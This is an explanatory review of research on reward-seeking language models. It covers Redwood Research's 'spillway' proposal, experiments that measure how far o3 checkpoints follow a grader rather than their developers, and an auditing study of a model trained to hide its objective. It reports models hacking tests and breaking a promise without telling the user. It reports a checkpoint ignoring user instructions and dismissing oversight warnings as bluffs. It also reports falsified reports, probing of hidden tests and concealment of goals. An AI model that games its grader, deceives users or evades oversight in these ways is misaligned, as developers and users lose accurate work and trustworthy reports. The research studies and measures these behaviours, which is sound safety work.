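Redwood Research's sample deployment prompt is less clear than the theory. In it, Redwood Research promises the model a high score "as long as you faithfully attempt to complete the tasks", but also describes the maximum score as unconditional. A condition could discourage dangerous actions, but Redwood Research warns that it might make the model focus on looking well behaved. An unconditional guarantee avoids this because looking well behaved can't raise the score.

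People could not tell from such a prompt what the satisfied model's objective is. If the model believes that its score is already at the maximum, it no longer has a motive to raise it, but everything it does then depends on A, which the specification does not include.

### The first experiment

*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* tested the idea on Llama 3.3 70B. The coding problems each had one test with an error that made its expected answer wrong by one, so a correct program could not pass them all. The prompt included the tests, which allowed the model to write the expected answers straight into its program. The experiment had four stages:

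1. The researchers finetuned the model on invented documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI with a "score-drive" that works like hunger. This is *synthetic document finetuning*, which presents a claim as true in many made-up articles so that the model comes to believe it. These documents made up 26.5% of the text. Ordinary web text made up 72.8%, and the remaining 0.7% described reward hacks.
2. They gave the model a *warm start* by finetuning it on 200 example answers to other coding problems. The prompts told the model that it was PRISM-4 and that its desire for score was unsatisfied. In the examples, it reasoned about the faulty tests and decided to hack.
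3. They trained it with GRPO on 93 problems, again telling it that the desire was unsatisfied.
4. They tested it on 10 new problems, telling it that the desire was satisfied.

By the end of RL, the model hacked nearly all the time in training. The researchers compared its behaviour at test time with that of models trained with inoculation prompts:

| Training method | Hacking at test time |
|---|---|
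| Spillway motivation with warm start | about 10% |
| Spillway motivation without warm start | about 100% |
| Best general inoculation prompt | about 50% |
| Inoculation prompt describing the specific hack | about 0% |

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is unequal, because the spillway model had two stages of training before RL and the inoculated models had none. An inoculated model might also have done better after a warm start of 200 examples in which it hacked only when given permission.

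Documents about a fictional AI were not enough, since without the warm start the model hacked as often at test time as in training. One published example shows what the warm start may have added. Two tests required different answers for the same input, so no honest program could pass. The model in the example noticed this and chose to hack, adding in its reasoning that it would have written a clean program if its score-drive had been satisfied. The researchers included no examples of a satisfied model behaving well, but this one described how such a model should behave.

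After the warm start and before RL, the model already hacked about 40% of the time when told that its desire was unsatisfied, and almost never when told that it was satisfied. RL raised these rates to about 100% and 10%, so the difference between the two prompts mostly remained. A model that starts at 40% has less hacking left to learn than one that starts at zero, but the researchers found that this did not fully explain why the difference remained. They picked out six of their 95 runs in which the model either learned a lot of hacking but didn't show it at test time, or learned little but hacked a lot at test time.

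The model would also hack less at test time if it had merely linked hacking to the training prompt. Readers of the experiment suggested some controls for this. One replaces the statements about satisfaction with two unrelated prompts, one for training and one for testing. If hacking still falls, satisfaction is not needed to explain the result. Another keeps the training prompt almost word for word at test time and changes only the few words that determine whether the desire is satisfied. If the model responds to the meaning of those words, hacking should fall as much as it did in the experiment. The published results include neither control, so they are only weak evidence of a referenced goal.

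The results also contradict a simple prediction of the theory, because the unsatisfied model hacked even on easy problems with correct tests, where an honest program earns the full score. The researchers attribute this to the warm start, in which an unsatisfied model always hacked, and suggest adding problems where it can score well honestly.

### Hacks that have become habits

This failure resembles what Redwood Research calls reflexive reward hacking, in which certain situations trigger a hack whether or not it serves a desire for score. Promising the model a perfect score would not stop such a habit. Redwood argues that reflexive hacks are easier to notice and train away, and that if a desire for score is prominent from the start, training should strengthen that desire more readily than new habits. This is plausible for simple hacks that recur in the same form. But the warm start used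 the same type of hack as the later RL, so the experiment does not show whether the method would work for hacks that developers did not anticipate.

Redwood Research warns that a model with a unified desire for score may be better than one that acts from habit at planning in new situations, including planning to deceive. It also warns that explaining the scheme draws the model's attention to being in training, which might make it more likely to behave well only to avoid being changed. It notes that inoculation prompting carries this second risk too.

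### Whether documents can change what hacking implies

The spillway proposal relies on the model associating its desire for score with good motives. Jose and Stastny's results cast doubt on whether documents can create that association. Before RL, they finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model came to describe hacking favourably and maintained this view in debates. It also judged its own hacks more leniently.

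When the finetuned model then learned to hack, however, it became more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents. It scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment across four runs, while the other models scored 0.25 to 0.36 across five. The documents had changed the model's stated opinion of hacking but had not protected it from emergent misalignment. Permitting hacking in the prompt still helped the finetuned model, though one of the inoculation prompts became unreliable.

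In another experiment, Jose and Stastny wrote documents linking reward hackers to consequentialism, the view that an action's results determine whether it is right. Llama did not strongly associate the two beforehand. After RL taught the model to hack, it gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. They conclude that documents on this scale can create a new association but do not easily override an old one.

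Jose and Stastny's documents did not describe a desire that developers can satisfy, so this was not a direct test of the spillway proposal. But Redwood Research hopes to rewrite existing associations between hacking and traits such as power-seeking, which is the harder task. The spillway experiment used 5.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about its fictional AI, compared with Jose and Stastny's 200 million. It also measured only hacking, so it did not show whether the spillway model became misaligned in other ways.

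### What motivates a satisfied model

In the formula A + λS, a guaranteed score makes the second term the same for every answer, so only A can give the model a reason to choose a good one. If RL has replaced the model's original motives with the desire for score, A is close to 0 for every answer, and the model has no reason to prefer an honest program to a hack or to no program at all.

Redwood Research considers this a central uncertainty. Wanting a high score is enough for a model to earn full reward in training, so training on flawed tasks need not preserve its other motives. Further alignment training might not restore them, because a model that wants a high score would give well-behaved answers to get one. Redwood Research suggests mixing alignment training with capabilities training, and finetuning on good examples in ways that do not reward score-seeking.

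When told it was satisfied, the model wrote honest programs at test time, which shows that it could still do ordinary coding but not that it was motivated to help. The original Llama did not learn to hack even after many RL steps with its default prompt, so telling the model it was satisfied may simply have brought back its earlier way of coding. A better test would use tasks where helping the user takes unusual effort and nobody can easily check the result.

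A model told that its score is already at the maximum may make less effort, even if its good motives survive. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares the model to a dog in training. A hungry dog works harder for food when obeying the trainer is the best way to get it. When the trainer cannot see the dog, or there is food lying around, hunger makes the dog less helpful. By this argument, satisfying a model's desire for score should help most on work that people cannot check, such as open-ended safety research, and could do harm on work with reliable tests.

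Part of the harm could come from the model making less effort. If it learned to try several approaches or think for a long time because this raised its score, it might stop once the score is guaranteed. Developers could offer extra score for effort, but that would give the model a reason to hack its score again.

The experiment could not measure this loss because every problem had a faulty test, so RL taught the model nothing useful. The researchers point out that leaving the model untrained would have been the best policy. A more realistic experiment would mix sound and faulty problems, then compare how many new sound problems the model solves when it is satisfied and when it is not.

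Developers could also train the satisfied model to do well on tasks that are easy to check. But if they reward it according to its answers, its score is no longer guaranteed to be 1, unless score and reward are separate. The researchers suggest either guaranteeing a score of at least 0.99 and letting the answer determine the rest, or openly telling the model that its score is fixed while its reward varies. In both cases, what the model is told would be true. The first option leaves a small reason to hack, and the second requires the model to care about its score and not its reward, although the two were identical in earlier training.

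### Outsiders who promise a score

A model that acts on statements about its score could also act on false ones. Someone outside the company might claim to have taken over the scoring, or promise to reward the model later for help now. Redwood Research wants the model's desire for a high score to cover only scoring that the developers have authorised, and only the current task. In its proposed text for the model's guidelines, Redwood explains that outside offers should not matter because an outsider who claims to score the model, or even alters its recorded rewards, does not change the weights of the model that developers deploy.

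The limit on the score offers some protection against bribes, because a satisfied model already expects a score of 1 and values nothing above that, so an outsider cannot outbid the developers. It does not offer the same protection against threats. Suppose an outsider claims that the model will score 0 unless it does something harmful, and the model gives this claim probability q. With λ equal to 3, and A equal to 1 for refusing and 0 for complying, refusing is worth 1 + 3(1 − q) and complying is worth 3. The model therefore gives in if q is above 1/3, or above 1/10 if λ is 10. A large penalty made Holtman's simulated agent easier to blackmail in much the same way.

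The model therefore has to trust its developers' statements about scoring and distrust the same statements from anyone else. The trusted information field could help it tell them apart if outsiders cannot write in the field and the model has been trained to ignore claims about scoring elsewhere in the prompt. The first experiment did not include such a field or any false promises from outsiders. Its statements about satisfaction were in the system prompt, where developers normally give instructions, so it is unknown how the model would respond to the same words from a user or a web page.

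## Language models that work out what the grader rewards

A language model can have beliefs about its reward function without being shown it. Its pretraining text includes a great deal about RL, and RL then gives it practice at producing whatever a grader accepts. The danger is that it will act on these beliefs when doing so conflicts with what its user or developer wants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can hack its reward from habit without being a reward-seeker, and a reward-seeker that believes its grader rewards honesty may behave very well. As long as the grader rewards exactly what the developers intend, nobody can tell a reward-seeker from a model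 that shares the developers' goals. This is the R and R′ problem again, with the grader's approval as R′.

### An odd number or an even one

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. While developing o3, OpenAI saved copies, or *checkpoints*, from an RL run that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. OpenAI reports that during some training of this kind, its models came to reason more about how their tasks were rewarded, graded or overseen. This increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games.

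*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a very simple test of whether reasoning about reward leads a model to disobey the user. For example, the user asks for an even number, but a stray field in the prompt hints that an odd number will earn the reward. The prompt contains no fictional scenario that the model could recognize as fake. A late checkpoint followed the hint consistently more often than an early one, and also more often than the finished o3.

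Over training, the model became more likely to follow hints in fields called "score" or "grade". It did not follow the hint when the field had a name like "cost" or "loss", so it was not simply following any conspicuous hint. The late checkpoint worked out the hint even when the experimenters wrote it in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language.

Telling the model not to follow the hint was only partly effective. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed it after the experimenters added increasingly emphatic statements that they did not want this behaviour and would consider it misaligned. It also did so when the prompt made a compliance check almost certain, or warned that a human would read its reasoning after any violation. In some of these cases the model concluded that the warning was a bluff, because the dataset was too large for anyone to review.

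The hint and the warning were both unsupported text in the same prompt, but the model acted on one and dismissed the other. This is a problem for any method that, like the spillway proposal, relies on a model believing what developers tell it about its score.

The results show that the late checkpoint gives a lot of weight to hints about reward, but not that it would do serious harm to earn reward. Choosing an odd or even number harms no one, and a model might suspect that whoever added the field wants to see whether it notices. The model did sometimes reason that the experimenters really intended it to follow the hint.

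Safety training probably explains why the finished o3 followed the hint less often. One of the experimenters considers it an open question how much the training removed the tendency rather than just masked it. This experimenter thinks that o3 often holds back because it recognises an alignment test, and that it still hacks rewards in ordinary use.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A prompt that describes the grader may look like a trap to the model. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research therefore change the model's beliefs with synthetic document finetuning. They train it on invented style guides, news articles and training manuals that describe what a grader rewards. The documents never show an AI acting on this information, because the model might then just copy that behaviour.

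The first experiments used choices of coding style that do not affect whether a program works, such as whether to build a Python list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. If a model learns from the documents that its grader rewards comprehensions and then writes more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. A model made the second kind of inference in early experiments. It had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would support the law, and started writing comprehensions.

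To rule this out, the researchers finetune two copies of the same model. One copy learns that the grader G prefers a style f and that another authority D, such as the developer, prefers the opposite, ¬f. The other copy learns the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy uses f, then

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer instead would have a negative gap.

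A model that already uses comprehensions 95% of the time can't increase its rate by much, however strongly it responds to the grader. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues therefore use log-odds:

Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − logit R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

where logit R = ln[R / (1 − R)]. With rates of 70% and 40%, Δ is 0.85 + 0.41, or about 1.25. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 99% counts as 2.40, while a rise from 50% to 59% counts as only 0.36.

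A simple model helps to interpret Δ. Let b be the log-odds of using f without any documents, and suppose the grader's preference shifts them by g and the developer's by d. The two copies then have log-odds of b + g − d and b − g + d, so

Δ = 2(g − d)

The model's ordinary coding preference, b, cancels out of Δ. But Δ measures only how much more the grader influences the model's code than the developer does. A gap of zero could mean that neither has any influence or that both have the same influence, and a growing gap could mean that the developer's influence has shrunk.

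### The gap over o3's training

The researchers applied this measure to four checkpoints from the o3 run. They compared the grader with the users of language models, with OpenAI's leadership, and with fictional European regulations, which served as a control because a coding model has little reason to care about them. For each checkpoint, they finetuned 36 models, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They trained each model on about 9,200 documents and then gave it 14 kinds of coding task.

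On average over these tasks, the gap between the grader and each of the other three authorities rose in the grader's favour from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The estimated probability of a rise was practically 100% in each case. The gaps among the other three changed much less, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the project, describes them as near zero. This helps with the ambiguity in Δ, because if European regulations have little influence on the model, and users and leadership have about as little, then most of the rise must come from the grader.

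The trend varied across tasks. In tasks that combined programming with an ethical dilemma, there was only a 17% probability that the grader's gap over users had grown. On a set of ordinary programming exercises, the change in the grader's gap was uncertain for every rival.

Later checkpoints also mentioned the information from the documents more often in their reasoning, so they may have followed the grader more partly because they more often recalled what it rewarded. To check this, Højmark and colleagues looked only at answers in which the model correctly recalled some authority's preference. The gap still grew, but this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on ten of the 14 kinds of task.

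That check leaves another problem, because the models almost always recalled the grader's preference and hardly ever anyone else's. A model that recalls only the grader's preference is not knowingly choosing the grader over its developers. It may be significant that the models recalled the grader's preference in particular, but in many of these answers the model probably noticed no conflict.

### Keeping a promise when the grader rewards honesty

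A second set of documents dealt with whether honesty comes before finishing the task, a more important matter than coding style. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other version swaps their preferences. The researchers gave the models a programming task that requires a certain editing tool. To get the access it needs, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use that tool.

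| Checkpoint | Breaks promise when it believes the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise when it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.21 |

In at least some of these cases, the model knew about the conflict. In one published example, which the researchers chose for its clarity, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that its program would fail the grader's tests if it kept its promise. It broke the promise and did not tell the user.

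The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards completion. It was therefore already dishonest, and the belief that its grader valued honesty made it mostly honest. Developers could steer such a model towards honesty by changing its beliefs, but it might stay honest only while it believed that someone was grading it.

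The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The gap was small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. Both tests resemble the situations in the documents, which probably made the grader's preference easier to remember than it would be in most real work.

### Testing the measure on models with known preferences

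The researchers also tried the measure on models whose preferences they knew. They finetuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please in every case. The copy trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points when choosing between comprehensions and loops.

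On three other kinds of task, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the copy rather than the measure, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this copy had learned its new preference least reliably. The copy favoured the grader less than the original did, which supports their explanation.

Redwood Research provided a more independent test by supplying two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during RL. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood Research had separately had the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5. The documents did not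 mention the kind of cheating the models had learned, so this training seems to have taught them something more general than a specific trick. The models that cheat generally had larger gaps in the other tasks too, except for Kimi K2.5 in the task with the promise.

Højmark and colleagues caution that all their evidence for a rise over training comes from one RL run in one family of models, and that most of the tasks were short. They had to adjust the documents and the finetuning many times before the method worked reliably, so a gap of zero in a new model might only mean that the documents had failed to instill the intended belief. Finetuning could also have changed the models in other ways, which the researchers did not check broadly.

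More capable models may also detect that the documents are invented. The researchers scanned about 80,000 answers and found only one that suggested the planted information might be a red herring. The scan could not detect doubts that did not appear in the answers.

### Putting the grader's preference in the prompt

Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would take far fewer resources and is closer to how developers would normally give a model access to its reward. Højmark and colleagues tried this by adding a short statement to a coding request, for example that the grader prefers double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones.

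When the prompt stated the grader's preference, both the early and late o3 checkpoints shifted towards it, regardless of where in the prompt the statement appeared. But models frequently ignored the statement unless the prompt also told them to think about each authority's preferences.

The size of the shift also varied. With the statement in the user's message, the grader's gap over users rose from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, while its gap over the leadership fell from 50 to 48. With the statement in the developer's instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. The researchers also tested GPT-5.5, a later model with safety training. With the statement in the user's message, it favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points in the two comparisons. When they added a short label suggesting a hidden task, the gaps fell to −9 and −5.

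The researchers' main explanation is that models increasingly reason about the purpose of a test. A model may decide that the stated preference is a trap, and that the real evaluator wants it to put the user first. It then gives the answer the user wants, but only because it thinks someone is grading it on that. GPT-5.5 did this more often than the o3 checkpoints, where clear cases were rare.

This explanation may be right, but the o3 evidence for it is indirect. The researchers expected reward-seeking to grow with training, and they trust the finetuned copies more partly because those copies show that growth. They acknowledge that the results from prompts do little to distinguish their explanation from the alternative. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps regardless of how reward-seeking it was.

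### Graders that a model can find

In some tests, the researchers left the grading program in the model's workspace, where the model could read it. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, both checkpoints searched for or opened grading material in roughly a quarter to a third of their attempts, the late checkpoint more often than the early one. This does not prove that they were trying to cheat, because programmers often read the tests for their code, and the count includes cases where the model came across the file while exploring.

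A model may try to learn about the grader even when developers hide it. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to gather information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

A model can be influenced by a grader without mentioning it. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the internal activations of its Claude Opus 4.8 model and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In a later model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic weakened the internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which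 is stronger evidence that the model uses the representation than detecting it with a probe would be.

These results complicate the question of whether reward access causes gaming. The o3 checkpoints' sensitivity to the grader grew during ordinary RL, and the coding tests that measured it did not state the grader's preference in the prompt. A model can evidently become sensitive to its grader without an input designed to describe it. The experiments did not compare models trained with and without a description of their grader, so they cannot show whether such a description would make reward-seeking worse.

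### Approval as an end or as a means

A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake (a *terminal* motive) or seek it to protect some other goal (an *instrumental* motive), for instance because a low score could lead developers to retrain it. Contrastive finetuning does not distinguish between them, since both kinds of model do what they believe the grader rewards. The difference matters because a model with an instrumental motive has no reason to seek approval from a grader that can no longer affect its plans.

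In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of the experimenters and a critic disagreed about o3's motive. The experimenter wrote that people often found the results less worrying because they took the late checkpoint for a model that simply wants reward on the current task. The experimenter thought the correct interpretation was "we can't tell what it is". The critic thought the simple explanation was close to the truth, because a model with long-term plans would not follow such an obvious hint. Doing so reveals its misalignment, and developers can easily find ways to reduce the behaviour.

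The experimenter replied that the checkpoint had not yet had safety training, so it had little reason to think that revealing bad behaviour would have bad consequences for it. It might also have judged, probably correctly, that developers would not do expensive retraining over a trick with an odd number. And a model that first sought reward to serve another goal could form such a strong habit of doing so that it stopped thinking about that goal on most tasks.

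In its written reasoning, the model went back and forth at length about what the experimenters wanted it to think they wanted, and a reader could find support there for almost any motive. The critic still thought the behaviour was revealing, despite the messy reasoning. The experimenter maintained that such a motive may be hard to classify as definitely terminal, and worried that people would treat loose evidence of reward-seeking as a sign that a model has no instrumental motive.

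According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a model might instead want each of its actions to be reinforced, or want developers to deploy it regardless of its reward. Redwood Research thinks people could probably spot an idealised reward-seeker at first, but is less confident that they could spot related kinds of model.

Researchers could extend contrastive finetuning to test whether a model has an instrumental motive for seeking approval. One copy of the model would learn that the grader's verdict determines whether developers modify it, and the other that the verdict has no later consequences. Both copies should try to please the grader if the model wants approval for its own sake, but the second should lose interest if the model wants approval only to avoid modification. The result would also matter for the spillway proposal, because a guaranteed score satisfies only a desire for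 the score itself.

### A model that exploits whatever flaws it believes in

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a model that tries to please reward models in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first finetuned Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 flaws in the reward models used to train chat assistants. According to these documents, for example, reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate was inappropriate, and lower scores to answers that advised people to see a doctor.

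The researchers then used finetuning and RL to train the model to exploit 47 of the flaws. The model also began to exploit the other five much more often, although nothing in this second stage of training had rewarded it for doing so. It would have had no reason to do this if it had learned only 47 separate habits. The results were similar when the researchers held out two other sets of five. The beliefs from the documents were important, because the model exploited the flaws far less when the researchers skipped the documents and gave it only the later training.

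They also tested whether people could redirect the finished model through its prompt. They gave it several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered flaw, such as a preference for unnecessary code formatting. They then asked a question about a different article. The model often applied the new preference in its answer. To check that it was not just suggestible, the researchers used articles that attributed similar preferences to other groups, such as mathematicians, and calculated

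score = rate when reward models have the preference − average rate when other groups have it

The score measures how much more often the model adopted a new preference when that preference belonged to reward models than when it belonged to other groups. For example, rates of 40% and 15% would give a score of 25 points. The actual score was near zero for the original Claude and for the model that had only read the documents. It rose as the researchers trained the model to exploit the 47 flaws.

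This model's goal is partly internalised and partly referenced. Its weights contain a general tendency to do whatever reward models reward, and its beliefs about what they reward determine how it acts on that tendency in a particular answer. Anyone who can place a convincing article in its prompt can therefore change its behaviour. Nobody designed the article as a control, and the user who asked the question may not want the result.

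### Finding the objective without knowing what to look for

Marks and colleagues also trained the model to hide its objective. One of the 47 flaws was that reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that reward-model errors might affect an AI's behaviour. The RL training also included hostile questions designed to make the model reveal its objective. Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model.

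| Team | Access | Result | Time | Total work by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | Found the objective | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | Found the objective | 11 hours | 31 hours |
| 3 | Conversations with the model, and training data | Found the objective | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Did not find it | over 14 hours | over 70 hours |

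Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features that people can try to interpret. Team 1 entered a sentence describing an AI with worrying behaviour, looked at which features became active, and found one linked to flaws in reward models. The team used this feature to find the invented documents, which made up only one in 10,000 of the texts it had received. Marks and colleagues later showed that a simpler search for texts with similar meaning could have found the same documents.

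Team 3 was not allowed to use sparse autoencoders. It wrote the start of the model's private notes, with words about what the model should remember not to mention, and had the model continue them hundreds of times. Some of the continuations mentioned reward models and a study from Oxford, which gave the team useful terms to search for in the training data.

Team 4 noticed many of the model's odd habits, but identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours that came from the hidden objective and never found their common cause. Without the training data, it could not rule out that developers had trained each habit separately. Its result suggests that people who only talk to a model may fail to recognise reward-seeking even when they see its effects.

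Auditors of a real model would probably have a harder task than the first three teams. This model learned its beliefs from a small set of documents that stated the flaws explicitly, while an ordinary model could pick up beliefs about graders from scattered remarks in its training text and from RL itself. However, developers would not normally train a model to hide its objective, as the researchers did here. Despite that training, the model could still describe its beliefs to anyone who knew what to ask, and it listed all 52 flaws when the researchers asked it directly about the fictional Oxford study.
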